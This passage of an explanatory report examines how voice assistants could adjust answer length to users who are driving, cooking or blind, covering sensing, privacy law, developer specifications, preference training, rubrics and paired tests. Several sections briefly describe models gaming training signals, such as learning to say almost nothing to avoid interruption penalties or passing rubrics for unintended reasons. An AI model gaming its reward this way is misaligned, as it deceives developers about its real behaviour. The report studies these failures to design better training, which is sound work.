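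Suppose that 60 of every 100 people who talk to an assistant in a moving car are driving, and that a camera identifies both drivers and passengers with 95% accuracy. It would mislabel three drivers as passengers and two passengers as drivers. Of the 41 people it labelled as passengers, about 7% would be driving. With the illustrative figures from the last section, that risk is still high enough to make a layered answer better than a long one for people labelled as passengers.

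Cars with several microphones can locate a voice directly. *CabinSep* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that separates overlapping voices and assigns each one to one of four cabin zones, using one microphone per zone. People who lean towards the next seat are the hardest to place. The software put them in the right zone 60.4% of the time when it was trained only on computer-simulated echoes. After further training on recordings of how sound travels inside a real cabin, accuracy rose to between 91.7% and 98.9%, depending on the recording method. The test recordings came from an electric car, and more than half were made while it was moving.

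A chatbot on the passenger's phone can take the user's seat into account only if the car sends it that information. Even then, the seat alone doesn't determine how long a spoken answer should be, because the driver hears whatever the car's speakers play. A long comparison of hotels is better shown on the passenger's own screen.

### People who always listen

Speaking to an assistant is weak evidence that someone is busy. Some people talk to it because they are blind, because dyslexia makes reading slow, or because they can't easily reach a screen. One older participant in *Screen or No Screen?* (2023), who used a wheeled walker, pointed out that people have to be close to a touchscreen to press its buttons.

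Even people whose eyes are busy may want a long text. Khan, Yoon and McGrenere studied people who use read-aloud apps for academic and professional documents while commuting or walking, or when their eyes are tired. The apps make these documents hard to skim, and a way to skip around would help these listeners more than a shorter text would.

Companies that make voice assistants usually advise developers to keep spoken replies short and simple. *Pardon?* (2022), a review of voice interfaces for blind and visually impaired people, argues that this advice underestimates blind users. Many of them remember long sequences of words better than sighted people do, so they may be able to follow longer and more complex replies.

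Many blind people also listen to speech much faster than the default speed. *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio*, a summary on the accessibility research site A11y Paradise, reports that blind participants preferred 250 to 780 words a minute, compared with a default of 200. *Audo-Sight* (2026), which describes an assistant for blind and low-vision people, cites research in which some listened at more than 500. At 500 words a minute, a 400-word answer lasts 48 seconds, compared with two minutes and 40 seconds at an ordinary speed of 150. A word limit that suits the ordinary speed is therefore far too strict for a fast listener.

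Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner (2021), in *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates*, give the best evidence on speed because they tested understanding, not preference. Their 1,409 volunteers answered questions that a screen reader spoke at different rates. Visually impaired people could generally follow faster speech than sighted people, but the difference was smaller than the two groups' preferred speeds suggest. According to A11y Paradise's summary of the paper, the raw averages were almost the same, at 55.7 and 55.2 on a 100-point scale, and the gap widened to about 7 points in a statistical model. The average listening rate for everyone was roughly 298 words a minute. Many sighted people could therefore listen faster than they usually do, and Bragg and colleagues recommend that devices offer a wider range of speeds.

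Assuming that every blind user wants more detail would be just as wrong. In *Insight* (2026), a study of a language-model tool that helps blind people use phone apps, some participants wanted briefer answers as they grew more familiar with the system, as did participants in an earlier study of a desktop tool. In *From Struggle to Success* (2026), which tested computer guidance for people who use screen readers, many participants wanted a direct instruction, while others preferred several solutions to choose from.

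One person's preferences can also change with the situation. In *Designing Conversational Multimodal 3D Printed Models with People who are Blind* (2023), a participant said they might slow the speech down on a noisy train, speed it up somewhere quiet, and want more words for difficult university material. Four others said they might choose slower speech for subjects that interested them. Speed and length therefore need separate controls, and an assistant shouldn't guess either from someone's use of speech.

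A false alarm harms these users more than a passenger because it happens so often. The passenger's problem ends with the journey. But if an assistant treats every spoken question as coming from someone with busy hands, a blind user gets short answers on everything, including subjects such as tax or a medical diagnosis, where a sighted person at a keyboard would get several paragraphs.

### Omissions that leave no trace

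Suppose someone at a desk asks aloud how to get red wine out of a blouse. The assistant assumes they are standing at a sink and gives only two steps, leaving out the warning that some cleaners damage silk. The answer sounds complete, so the person doesn't ask for more, and later ruins the blouse, which is silk, with the wrong cleaner.

A company can notice needlessly long answers by counting how often listeners interrupt. Someone who has heard too little leaves, just as a satisfied user would, so it is hard to say how often overly short answers fail people. The nearest evidence is indirect, such as the cooks who never heard the last step of their recipes and the spoken replies about a fall downstairs that didn't mention medical attention.

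The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sometimes requires more than a short, correct answer. When a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, the preferred reply estimates about 100 and lists the assumptions behind that number. Giving only the estimate counts as a violation because the explanation is missing. The Model Spec also calls for longer answers to questions about complicated topics and requests for step-by-step advice. A user who knows this standard would have no reason to suspect that the assistant had left out the explanation because of background noise.

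A wrong guess about urgency can also make an answer less clear. *Audo-Sight* sends urgent questions down a faster route that skips the final polishing of the reply. That makes sense for someone about to step off a kerb, but a person who only sounded hurried gets a rougher answer without needing the speed.

The assistant can fix most of this by saying "That's the short version", which takes less than two seconds. Unlike an offer to explain silk, this phrase works even when the assistant has guessed wrong about which details matter, because the user learns that something was left out.

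### Remarks and stereotypes

OpenAI's Model Spec includes a guideline against unprompted personal comments. In one example, a user asks for help with an algebra problem while a television is on in the background. The good reply asks what the problem is, while the bad one suggests turning the television off first, which OpenAI calls a "presumptuous judgment". In another example, a video shows a user in traditional clothing who asks for dinner recipes. The bad reply mentions the outfit and suggests dishes from the culture it seems to indicate, while the good one asks which cuisines or ingredients the user prefers.

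The two bad replies fail for different reasons. The remark about the television is rude because the assistant says it aloud. If it had just explained the algebra in shorter steps and repeated each equation, the user would probably have had no complaint, even if the television was in someone else's room. But if the assistant suggested the same recipes without mentioning the outfit, it would still be stereotyping the user, who would be less likely to notice.

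An assistant can use signs of what someone is doing, such as a running tap, to change the format of its answer without mentioning it. It shouldn't guess what people can understand or want to eat from signs of who they are, such as their clothes, their accent or the look of their home.

An elderly-sounding voice is not a good reason to give slower, simpler replies, even if they might seem considerate. The older people in *Screen or No Screen?* who answered by voice asked for a more interactive conversation, which need not be a simpler one. The Model Spec also tells assistants to avoid patronising language and over-explaining. A request to repeat something is much better evidence that someone needs slower speech than the sound of their voice is.

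The assistant should sometimes mention what it has noticed, such as a smoke alarm sounding while the user asks about homework. The Model Spec allows this because context can override its guidelines without an explicit instruction. The assistant may also need to explain why it is holding something back, as in "I'll save the full comparison until you've parked." Otherwise, it can usually describe the answer without mentioning the user's situation. For example, it can say "Here's the short version" instead of "I can hear you're washing up", which could make the user wonder what else the microphone has picked up.

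It is unclear how often assistants make remarks like these. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, but the document gives no error rate for this guideline.

### What the sensors collect

The data that would make these guesses more accurate can reveal far more than whether someone's hands are free. The methods in *Preventing Handheld Phone Distraction for Drivers by Sensing the Gripping Hand* use a phone's motion sensors and touchscreen to infer which hand is holding it and which finger is tapping the screen. Apple's older driving feature used location to estimate whether someone might be driving, or was near home, work or a predicted destination. Apple says the location data it collects for this doesn't personally identify the user, but the phone still has to infer where they live and work.

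Sound and video also capture people who never chose to use the assistant, such as a visitor in the kitchen. Microphones that separate voices by seat can record what each passenger says. Speech can be both the most useful part of the sound and the most private. The smart-glasses models in an earlier section guessed people's goals better from a transcript of their speech.

People may accept a device that senses their surroundings when they get a lot in return. For *What do Blind and Low-Vision People Really Want from Assistive Smart Devices?* (2025), researchers asked 24 blind and low-vision people which tasks they most wanted help with. All 24 wanted to ask the device questions for at least one of those tasks, and nine wanted to ask about their surroundings, which would generally require a camera. A camera could read them a menu or describe a street. Yet the paper cites earlier studies in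 which most participants worried about privacy with speech-based devices. Someone who would get only an answer of a more suitable length to a question about a stain has much less reason to accept a microphone that listens between questions.

When Apple's Driving Focus is on, apps with the owner's permission can detect that notifications are silenced, but not which Focus is on. A phone could similarly send an assistant only a "keep it short" signal, with no sound, video or location. But the assistant then couldn't distinguish a driver from someone in a meeting, who could happily read a page.

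Laws on inferring personal facts vary by place. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for handling recordings, images or locations of identifiable people, and limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose. It sets stricter conditions, such as explicit consent, for data about health, ethnic origin or religion. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these conditions can also cover data that reveals such facts only indirectly. A stored guess that a user is blind could count as health data, and a guess about someone's culture from their clothes as data about ethnic origin. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer race or religion from people's biometric data, though a guess based on clothes alone seems to fall outside that ban.

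In the United States, privacy law varies by state. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face. An assistant that only classifies sounds may not need a voiceprint, but one that recognises which member of the household is speaking probably does. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, which matters for a device that keeps recording while the user chats with a friend. In 2016, NHTSA raised the privacy risk of connecting phones to cars, but only encouraged companies to reduce it.

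### Correcting the guess

An assistant should state its guess about the user's situation when that guess has led it to leave something out or put it off, because the user can't correct a guess they don't know about. If it has only used shorter sentences, it doesn't need to mention the guess, since a wrong one does little harm and the user can ignore it.

Users should be able to correct a wrong inference with one phrase, such as "I'm the passenger" or "long version", as with the "I'm Not Driving" button. The assistant should then revise the answer it just gave. People in *Screen or No Screen?* who answered diary questions by voice wanted to go back and change earlier answers. Similarly, a passenger who corrects the assistant wants the hotel comparison, not a promise of longer answers later.

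Drivers can misuse an override that is easy to use. The Federal Register notice describes a stricter design in which the phone limits its functions above a certain speed and unlocks them only after a quick task, meant to be easy for passengers but nearly impossible for drivers in the time allowed. That could make sense for unlocking video, but it would be a poor way to decide how long a spoken answer should be, because a driver who attempted the task would be looking at the phone.

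A standing preference such as "I always want the full answer" saves a blind user from making the same request every day. The assistant can store it without also storing a guess about the user's eyesight, which would be sensitive information. *From Struggle to Success* suggests letting screen-reader users choose a beginner or advanced level, and *Insight* proposes learning from how people use the tool. An explicit choice is safer at first, because someone who never asks for more detail may not know it is available.

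Inferences about a user's physical situation should expire automatically. OpenAI tells its models to lean towards assuming that earlier context still applies when a message might be a follow-up or a change of subject, while taking into account the time between messages. That works for the topic of a conversation, but hands rarely stay wet for an hour. An assistant that guessed someone was at the sink should drop the guess after a few minutes without new evidence.

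An assistant that guesses a user is driving should keep assuming so until there is some sign that the journey has ended, since stopping too early could mean missing that they are still driving. If the user has said "I'm the passenger," the assistant should stop relying on that at the same point.

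## How developers specify and train the behaviour

An assistant will drop an old guess that the user's hands are wet, or put the bleach warning in its first reply, only if developers have asked for that behaviour and the model has learned to follow their instructions. Developers can ask for it in a published specification that covers all their products or in the system message for one product. They can also change the model's default behaviour through training.

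### OpenAI's target for length

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives reasons for both long and short answers. Long answers can be more thorough and educational, and they can give the user something complete, such as a whole email. Short answers avoid hitting the limit on message length and don't waste the user's time or the developer's money on redundant text. These reasons apply whatever the user is doing. The point about time comes closest to addressing the user's situation, since a wasted minute usually matters more to someone driving than to someone reading.

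Voice has its own section. A system message indicates whether the model is working from a transcript or hearing the user directly. Under "Be concise and conversational", spoken replies should be a reasonable length. Under "Adapt length and structure to user objectives", the model should follow the back-and-forth of conversation and respond to changes of subject or tone.

OpenAI explains these guidelines through sample replies and sets no limit in seconds. When a user asks how similar humans and chimpanzees are, the good reply answers in three sentences and stops, while the bad one ends by asking what the user likes best about chimpanzees. When a user is planning a 30th birthday party, the good reply mentions the venue, guest list, food and decorations, then asks whether they want a detailed list. The party reply is nearly a layered answer, but its first layer gives a busy person little to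 act on.

If a user asks aloud for the causes of the First World War "in detail", OpenAI's example of a good reply is about 180 words long, or 72 seconds at an ordinary speaking rate. OpenAI marks a reply of about 55 words as a violation because it ignores the request for detail. The "objectives" in the guideline are therefore what the user asks for, so a driver who asked the same question would get a reply of the same length.

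In one example, the user gives a cue about their situation by saying, "I'm just outside walking my dog and talking to my neighbor." In the good reply, the assistant says it hopes the dog is having a great day, and in the bad one it repeats the user's words first. OpenAI uses the exchange to discourage repetition and doesn't suggest that someone talking to a neighbour might want shorter answers for a while. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI never mentions driving or gives busy hands as a reason to shorten an answer.

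OpenAI's Model Spec leaves room for a model to adjust the length of its reply to the user's physical situation. OpenAI gives every instruction in the Spec a level of authority. Users and developers have to override a "user-level" default explicitly, but context alone can override a "guideline". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone and style should adapt to context in this way, while truthfulness should not. Both of the Spec's passages on the length of spoken replies are guidelines, so a remark like "it's in the sink now" is enough to justify a shorter reply.

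The instruction to give longer answers for step-by-step advice is in a user-level passage. On a strict reading, a cook would have to ask for shorter steps before the assistant could give them. Under the same passage, the assistant should respond with "what the moment calls for", so a sensible reading allows it to adapt, but adding a sentence about users whose hands are busy would make this explicit.

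### What OpenAI asks for in emergencies

The rules on imminent danger have the highest authority, so developers cannot switch them off. They cover what the assistant should say and when, but not how long it should take. For example, if the assistant sees a user walk away from a lit stove, it should stay silent until black smoke comes from the pan.

The sample reply about a gas leak correctly puts the advice to leave in the first few seconds. But it takes 55 words, includes the phrase "you might consider leaving", and ends with a disclaimer that the assistant isn't a trained professional. Someone standing in the kitchen would be helped more by "Leave now. Don't touch any switches. Call the gas emergency line from outside." That version takes about five seconds, but it breaks the rule as written, because OpenAI asks for a disclaimer about expertise and warns against being prescriptive. A developer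 building a smart speaker couldn't remove the disclaimer with a prompt.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. The updates mostly concern teenagers, with some changes on false premises and on how models describe their own abilities. The notes list no change to the guidance on length or voice.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives more general guidance. Anthropic asks Claude to look for the goal behind a request and for "background desiderata", the unstated standards for a good answer. For instance, a programmer who asks for a bug fix probably doesn't want the code rewritten in another language. By the same reasoning, someone who is cooking probably wants one step at a time, though the constitution sets no length for spoken replies.

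Anthropic also asks Claude to give basic safety information or direct people to emergency services when someone's life is at risk, even if the business deploying Claude has told it to stick to other subjects. This is close to a rule that Claude must include critical content however short its answer has to be.

Google's published guidelines for the Gemini app cover harmful content but not response length. The clearest sign of how Gemini is meant to behave in a car is the system message extracted from Waymo's taxis, which limits most responses to one to three sentences.

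OpenAI's approach is easier to check because anyone can compare a model's reply with the samples, while Anthropic's extends more easily to situations nobody listed. For this behaviour, a developer would probably want both a general principle for unforeseen cases and a specific rule for driving, where a mistake could injure someone.

OpenAI defends specific rules on much the same grounds as stable defaults, and adds that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". A rule can save the model from working out how to respond to a driver, but the model still has to recognise that the user is driving.

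### Instructions in a prompt

The easiest way to change the length of answers is to specify a length in the system message. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026), for developers using its speech model gpt-realtime, suggests a section headed "Length" containing one line, "2–3 sentences per turn". The guide recommends this kind of instruction when replies are flat, too wordy or inconsistent.

Limiting the number of sentences only loosely limits how long an answer takes to say. One sentence in the sample answer about the First World War has 30 words, and three of that length would take 36 seconds to say. A word limit would control the time more closely, but any fixed limit can cut something the user needs. The reordered answer about the pan of burning oil uses three sentences on the heat, the lid and the water, so a three-sentence limit would cut the fourth, which tells the user to get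 out and call the fire service.

Several other instructions in the guide suit a customer service line, its main example, but would cause trouble for someone who is cooking or driving.

| Instruction in the guide | What it is for | Where it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Do not repeat the same sentence twice | Stops the assistant sounding robotic | A cook asks to hear the step again |
| Speak fast without sounding rushed, and keep the content the same | Saves time without losing information | A listener under heavy load wants slower speech |
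| Respond only to clear audio, and otherwise ask the user to clarify | Stops replies to coughs and background noise | Someone shouts over a smoke alarm |
| Before looking something up, say a short line such as "I'm checking that now" | Covers the delay | The same line comes before every step of a long task |

OpenAI's guide warns that conflicting or ambiguous instructions make the model perform worse. A developer who wants a cooking assistant to repeat steps on request therefore shouldn't just add that rule below a ban on repetition. The guide includes a ready-made prompt that asks GPT-5 to find such conflicts. OpenAI also improved the handling of noisy input by changing one word in the instructions, from "inaudible" to "unintelligible".

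The model also follows sample phrases closely and may overuse them. If a developer gives "That can wait until you've parked" as a sample, the assistant might say it to a driver who asks for the nearest petrol station. Samples for several kinds of request, including at least one that the assistant should answer straight away, would make this less likely.

Two features of the guide suit busy users. OpenAI lets developers change the playback speed without changing the wording, so a blind user who listens at twice the usual speed can still get full answers. The guide also shows how to divide a conversation into stages, each with a condition for moving on. In its example, the assistant doesn't move past the phone number until the caller confirms it. A cooking assistant could wait to give the next step until the cook reports that the garlic has browned, which is safer than moving on at the first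 "okay".

Some developer tools support separate instructions for speech and text. LiveKit, a framework for building voice agents, lets a developer write one shared prompt with audio and text versions of particular lines. In its scheduling assistant example, the assistant is instructed to confirm dates out loud in audio and to skip the confirmation in text. A developer could also write versions for a car or a watch, but the product would need a way to identify the device it was running on.

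### The car-wash question inside a long prompt

A prompt that works in a test can fail in a product. In 2026, researchers studied this with the car-wash question from *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. A prompt that made the model set out the situation and the goal before answering worked on its own, but largely failed inside a working product's long prompt, among instructions on other matters.

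The order of the reply is a plausible reason for the error. Developers often tell a model to give the answer first, especially when listeners are busy. A model that begins with "Walk" has then committed to that answer before processing where the car is. The instruction that makes a reply easier to use could therefore also make it more likely to be wrong.

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec addresses a version of this problem by ranking error avoidance above a direct answer when a model faces a hard question and can't reason privately first. By 2026, according to OpenAI, its models had learned through training to work through such questions before answering, and the August update removed outdated guidance for models that didn't reason first.

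Private reasoning lets a model think before it replies and still open the reply with the answer, but it takes time. In January 2026, OpenAI cut the thinking time in two of ChatGPT's settings after observing that people preferred faster responses. Someone waiting at a stove may be even less patient. The short line a model writes before a lookup can fill a pause of a few seconds, but it doesn't help much in an emergency such as a pan fire.

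The car-wash result suggests that an instruction such as "Work out what the user is doing, then choose the length" might work well in a ten-line prompt and do almost nothing in one of several hundred lines. Developers therefore need to test it inside the full prompt, and again whenever someone adds an unrelated line.

### Training on answers that people have heard

Training makes a behaviour less dependent on any one prompt. The usual method for style is *preference training*, which adjusts a model towards the answers that people or a scoring model prefer in comparisons. Raters usually read the answers, so the model learns to give answers that look good on a screen.

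Cho and colleagues tried to correct this in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, the study whose raters also marked spoken answers down for length. The work dates from 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, but the steps would be the same now:

1. They generated answers under a wide range of prompts, some of which asked for qualities that suit speech, so that answers to the same question differed in how easy they were to follow by ear.
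2. People listened to pairs of answers and chose the better one, which produced more than 20,000 judged pairs.
3. The researchers used the pairs to train two small open models in two ways. In one, called proximal policy optimisation, a separate scoring model learns to predict the listeners' choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. In the other, direct preference optimisation, there is no scoring model. The training raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

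Researchers tried both training a model and giving it a prompt based on advice for radio writers. Each method made answers more suitable for speech, and combining them worked best. On average, people judged answers from the combined approach better than or equal to the original model's in 76.2% of comparisons.

The gain from combining the two methods suggests that a developer who has trained a model for speech should still tell it when it is speaking. But the listeners had nothing else to do, so their choices show which answers are pleasant to hear, and these may not be the ones a person can follow while chopping onions. Someone could repeat the study with listeners who are cooking or using a driving simulator, though each judgement would cost more.

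Outsiders cannot easily tell how far companies have adopted this method. OpenAI deliberately leaves training recipes out of the Model Spec and says only that different aspects of behaviour often need different techniques.

### Why ordinary preference data favours long answers

A person comparing two written answers at a desk may pick the longer one because it is more likely to include the point they were looking for, it looks like more work, and they can skip whatever they don't need. A scoring model trained on such choices can learn to reward length itself. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the rise in scores during training came from longer answers, and that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the benefits of preference training.

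That study is old, and developers have since learned to correct for length, though evidently not completely. In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses".

Changing the length of answers can also have side effects. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The company had meant the update to improve answer length, but its monitoring detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI didn't explain the connection, and the version may have included other changes.

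In March 2026, OpenAI made another correction that affects layered answers, training GPT-5.3 Instant to use less "teaser-style" phrasing, such as "If you want…". Many people at desks were probably tired of these offers, but listeners rely on them more than readers do, and the Model Spec's sample answer about the First World War ends with one. A model that learned from screen users to drop them would need another way to tell listeners there is more, such as "That's the short version".

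Some improvements help everyone. A February 2026 update made GPT-5.2 Instant put the most important information first more reliably when people asked for advice or instructions. This helps a driver even if the model has not inferred that they are driving.

### Making the score depend on the situation

No single length is right for every user, so removing the bias towards length doesn't solve the problem. The score has to depend on the user's situation as well as on the question and the answer.

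A small example shows what happens when it doesn't. Scoring models usually give each answer a number, *r*, and predict that a person will choose answer A over answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(*r*B − *r*A))

Suppose that 80% of people at a desk prefer a long answer about wine stains to a short one, but only 10% of people at a sink do. If 90% of the judgements come from people at desks, the long answer wins 73% of all comparisons. A scoring model that receives only the question and the two answers will score the long one about 1.0 higher. Training will then push the assistant towards the long answer for everybody, including people at a sink. A scoring model that also receives the situation can score the long answer 1.4 higher at the desk and 2.2 lower at the sink.

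These percentages are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. More data of the same kind only makes the scoring model's estimate of the average more precise.

The remedy is to put the same question in several situations and judge the answers separately in each. For every version, the developer writes a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer must do and what should cost it marks. For the wine stain, the rubrics might look like this:

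| Situation in the training example | A good answer | Loses marks for |
|---|---|---|
| Typed on a laptop | Covers fabrics, stain removers and the dryer | Stopping after two steps |
| Spoken, with "it's in the sink now" | Gives one action and "don't rub", then waits | Reading out the whole method |
| Spoken in a car, with nothing about who is driving | Says it can wait until they park | Starting with how to blot |
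| Spoken in a car, with "I'm the passenger" | Explains the method in short stretches | Telling them to wait until they park |
| Typed on a laptop, with "I drove home with it still wet" | Same as the first row | Shortening the answer because of the word "drove" |

The last row tests for false alarms. OpenAI notes that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave badly in new situations. A model could score well on the other rows by learning to answer in one sentence whenever the user mentions cars, and then do the same for someone comparing car insurance at a desk. Other cases should test questions that have a short answer in any situation, such as the population of the United States, and questions where the user has asked for a full answer.

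Pairing situations also keeps the scoring model from learning a general preference for longer or shorter answers. If the same two answers appear in both situations, with the long one preferred at the desk and the short one at the sink, a fixed bonus for length helps the model predict one choice and hurts it equally on the other. With equal numbers of both, the best bonus is therefore zero, and the model can get both choices right only by using the cue to the user's situation.

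The mix of users in the training set also matters. Suppose a short answer scores 1 for a constrained user and 0.2 for a free one. If 80% of the examples involve constrained users, a model that always gives the short answer averages 0.84 and has little to gain from using cues. With an even split, it averages 0.6 and has more to gain.

An even split creates a different problem, because most typed questions probably come from people who are free to read. A model trained on that split may assume that half of its users have wet hands. Since a miss can do several times as much harm as a false alarm, even a modest overestimate would lead the model to give short answers to people at desks. The examples without any cue should follow the proportions in real use, as far as the developer can estimate them. The paired examples can stay evenly split, because their purpose is to teach the model what a cue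 means.

Training examples should also present the cues in the form a product would receive them. Hardly any assistant receives a label reading "The user is driving", though one would be easy to learn from. A model that works from transcripts needs examples of what people say in cars, including transcription errors, and a model that takes in sound needs audio with engine noise. Examples for a car app should include the app's actual system message.

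A program can do part of the scoring by counting words and working out how long a reply would take to say. This avoids relying on another language model, which may favour long answers. A person or a model has to judge whether the first sentence can stand alone. An answer that leaves out critical content should fail outright, because otherwise training for shorter answers would reward the model for cutting a safety warning, such as one about bleach.

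The rubrics would be only as good as the evidence behind them, and there is little evidence on how long an answer to a driver should be. A developer who writes "no more than 25 words" into a rubric is making a reasonable guess. Training would then make that guess a fixed part of the model's behaviour, so the limits should be easy to revise.

### Learning from interruptions

Judged comparisons are expensive, and products already generate a lot of data on what users do. An interruption seems to show that the answer was too long. A system could shorten its replies to a user who often interrupts, or a company could use interruptions from millions of conversations as a training signal.

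Interruptions are hard to interpret because people interrupt for many reasons. They may have heard enough, the answer may be wrong, the next step may have become urgent, or they may not be talking to the assistant. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who says "See you later, Terry!" to someone in the room while the assistant is describing the colours of the sky. The assistant should carry on from where it stopped. Training that treated this goodbye, or a cough, as a complaint would teach the assistant the wrong behaviour.

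Longer answers are also more likely to be interrupted by these accidents, because there is more time for one to happen. Suppose something unrelated to the answer interrupts the assistant once every five minutes of speech, on average. An 18-second answer would have about a 6% chance of an accidental interruption, and a 54-second answer about 16%. If training penalised every interruption equally, the longer answer would be penalised for accidents nearly three times as often, regardless of its quality, and the surest way for a model to avoid the penalty would be to say almost nothing.

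Silence is just as hard to interpret, because a driver who lets a long answer run to the end may have listened to it or may have stopped paying attention partway through. Drivers in the Gemini Live study did not seem to notice the extra load, so they would have had little reason to cut an answer short.

What the user says after the interruption is much better evidence. "Just tell me the temperature" means the answer was too long or in the wrong order. "Wait, go back" means it went too fast. A new question on the same subject suggests the user had heard enough of the last answer, and "Sorry, carry on" means the length was probably fine. A developer could train only on the cases where the user's next few words make the reason for the interruption clear.

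Interruptions give little information about what an answer left out, so training on them alone would make answers shorter with every round. The developer would have to weigh them against requests for more, such as "long version" or "what about silk?", and require critical content regardless of either signal.

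## Testing whether a model adapts correctly

After training a model to give drivers shorter answers, a developer can easily check that it does. It is harder to check that the model shortens its answers only for drivers and that the shorter answers are still safe. Both checks require asking the model the same question in several situations, and the questions should not come from its training data.

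### One question, four versions

Anyone with access to an assistant can build a small paired test of this kind. The tester picks a question that deserves several paragraphs for someone reading the answer, such as what to do when a car's tyre pressure light comes on, and asks it in four ways.

| Version | What the user says | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "What should I do if the tyre pressure light comes on?" | Explains the causes, how to check the pressures and when to get help |
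| Real cue | "I'm driving and the tyre pressure light's just come on. What should I do?" | Slow down gently, don't brake or steer sharply, and check the tyres at the next safe place to stop |
| Decoy | "I'm at my desk revising for my driving test. What should I do if the tyre pressure light comes on?" | Same as the plain version |
| Preference | "I'm driving and the tyre pressure light's just come on. Give me the full explanation." | Starts like the real-cue answer, then gives the rest in short stretches |

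The decoy mentions driving too, so a model that shortens its answer whenever that word appears will fail. The plain version provides a baseline, because some models give everyone short answers.

The tester needs a rule for what counts as adapting before looking at any answers. For instance, an answer might count if it takes less than 15 seconds to say (about 37 words at 150 words a minute) and its first sentence tells the user what to do. The test should leave out questions that have a short answer in any situation, because every version would pass.

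One question is weak evidence, so a useful test needs about 100 of them, on cooking, repairs and first aid as well as cars. Each version should also run several times. *EVA-Bench* tests voice agents on every scenario five times, and differences between runs of the same scenario accounted for 40% to 80% of the variation in an AI judge's scores.

### Four scores

The answers to these questions give four scores:

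1. **Adaptation:** the share of real-cue answers that meet the rule.
2. **Decoys:** the share of decoy answers that meet the same rule, which should be close to zero.
3. **Critical content:** the share of shortened answers that keep everything on a checklist written beforehand for that question.
4. **Needless mention:** the share of answers that remark on the user's situation when they have neither left anything out nor put anything off.

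Suppose a model shortens its answer in 80 of 100 real cases and 30 of 100 decoys. Its separation is the difference, 50 points. A model that always shortens scores 100 for adaptation, but its separation is zero because it also shortens all 100 decoys. A model that never shortens also has a separation of zero. The selectivity scores for the car-wash questions are calculated the same way.

With 100 questions of each type, the margin of error on that 50 is about 12 points either way, so a developer who changes the prompt and gets 55 doesn't have good evidence of an improvement.

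The subtraction also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. With the illustrative penalties from earlier, 9 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the model in the example averages 1.8 per constrained user and 0.3 per free user. If a tenth of users are constrained, the overall average is 0.45, half that of always giving the short answer or always giving the long one. But if more than about 28% are constrained, as they probably would be in a car app, always giving the short answer has a lower average penalty. Evaluators should therefore report both rates alongside the difference. Because decoys are deliberately tricky, the false-alarm rate among ordinary users at desks should be lower than 30%.

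A high score for critical content can be misleading. If 72 of the 80 shortened answers keep everything on the checklist, the score is 90%, but eight drivers got an answer missing a safety instruction. The tester should also check the same model's plain answers, since some may have lacked the instruction before any shortening.

Decoys are easy to leave out of a test. *Keep It InMind* (2026), a set of 125 tasks on how AI agents use what they remember, acknowledges that an agent could learn to warn people too often, because the scoring gives credit for applying the relevant fact and no penalty for being overeager.

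### Constraints hidden in a simulated phone

Some tests of unstated constraints put the model in an environment where it can look for them. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents 205 scenarios in which an AI agent operates a simulated iPhone. In one, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can both listen to a podcast with one earbud each.

The literal task is to pair and connect the AirPods. The phone is set to stereo, so each earbud would play only one channel, and the balance is set far to the right. To pass, the agent must also turn on mono audio, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which stops when the mono setting changes. The user mentions none of this, but the agent can find it in the audio settings.

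Each scenario is a text file that lists the apps and settings, what every action does, some hidden rules (such as the podcast stopping) and a checklist for passing. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone, using the file to work out what each action changes. The agent being tested gets the user's request and a description of the apps and settings, but not the hidden rules or the checklist.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models. The best, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. A model must meet every item on a scenario's checklist to pass, and GPT-5.2 Pro met 72.7% of the items on average. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, which partly explains the low scores. A common reason agents met only some of the requirements was that they acted without first checking things like the calendar or the current settings.

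Labelbox, where both researchers work, has newer scores from the first half of 2026 on its *Implicit intelligence* leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.6 leads the 30 entries with 53.2%, give or take about 7 points. Newer models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 45.9% at most and GPT-5.4 Pro 43.9%. The leaderboard includes no models released since the first half of 2026.

We can learn little about answer length from these scores because the checklists cover what the agent does to the phone. The agent also can't ask the user anything. Every scenario hides a constraint, so the pass rate doesn't measure how often an agent would act on a constraint that isn't there. A chatbot also has no settings page that would show its user has flour on both hands. The checklists are still worth copying, because a criterion like "The balance is between 0.45 and 0.55" leaves a grader much less room for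 opinion than "the agent was considerate".

### Background sound and tone of voice

Voice benchmarks can convey the user's constraint through sound alone. The words must then be neutral, or a model could pass by reading a transcript. *EchoMind* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,137 such remarks, most of them in three spoken versions. The variations include whispering, coughing, rain, an alarm and bus noise.

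The researchers tested 12 models, and an AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it took account of what the model could hear. The best model, GPT-4o-Audio, averaged 3.42. When the researchers told it the cue in words, its score rose to 4.45. Much of the difficulty was therefore in picking up the cue. Detecting background sounds was among the hardest tasks. The score may reward replies that a user would find odd. For example, "It sounds as if you're on a bus" would probably score well here but count as a needless mention in the paired test.

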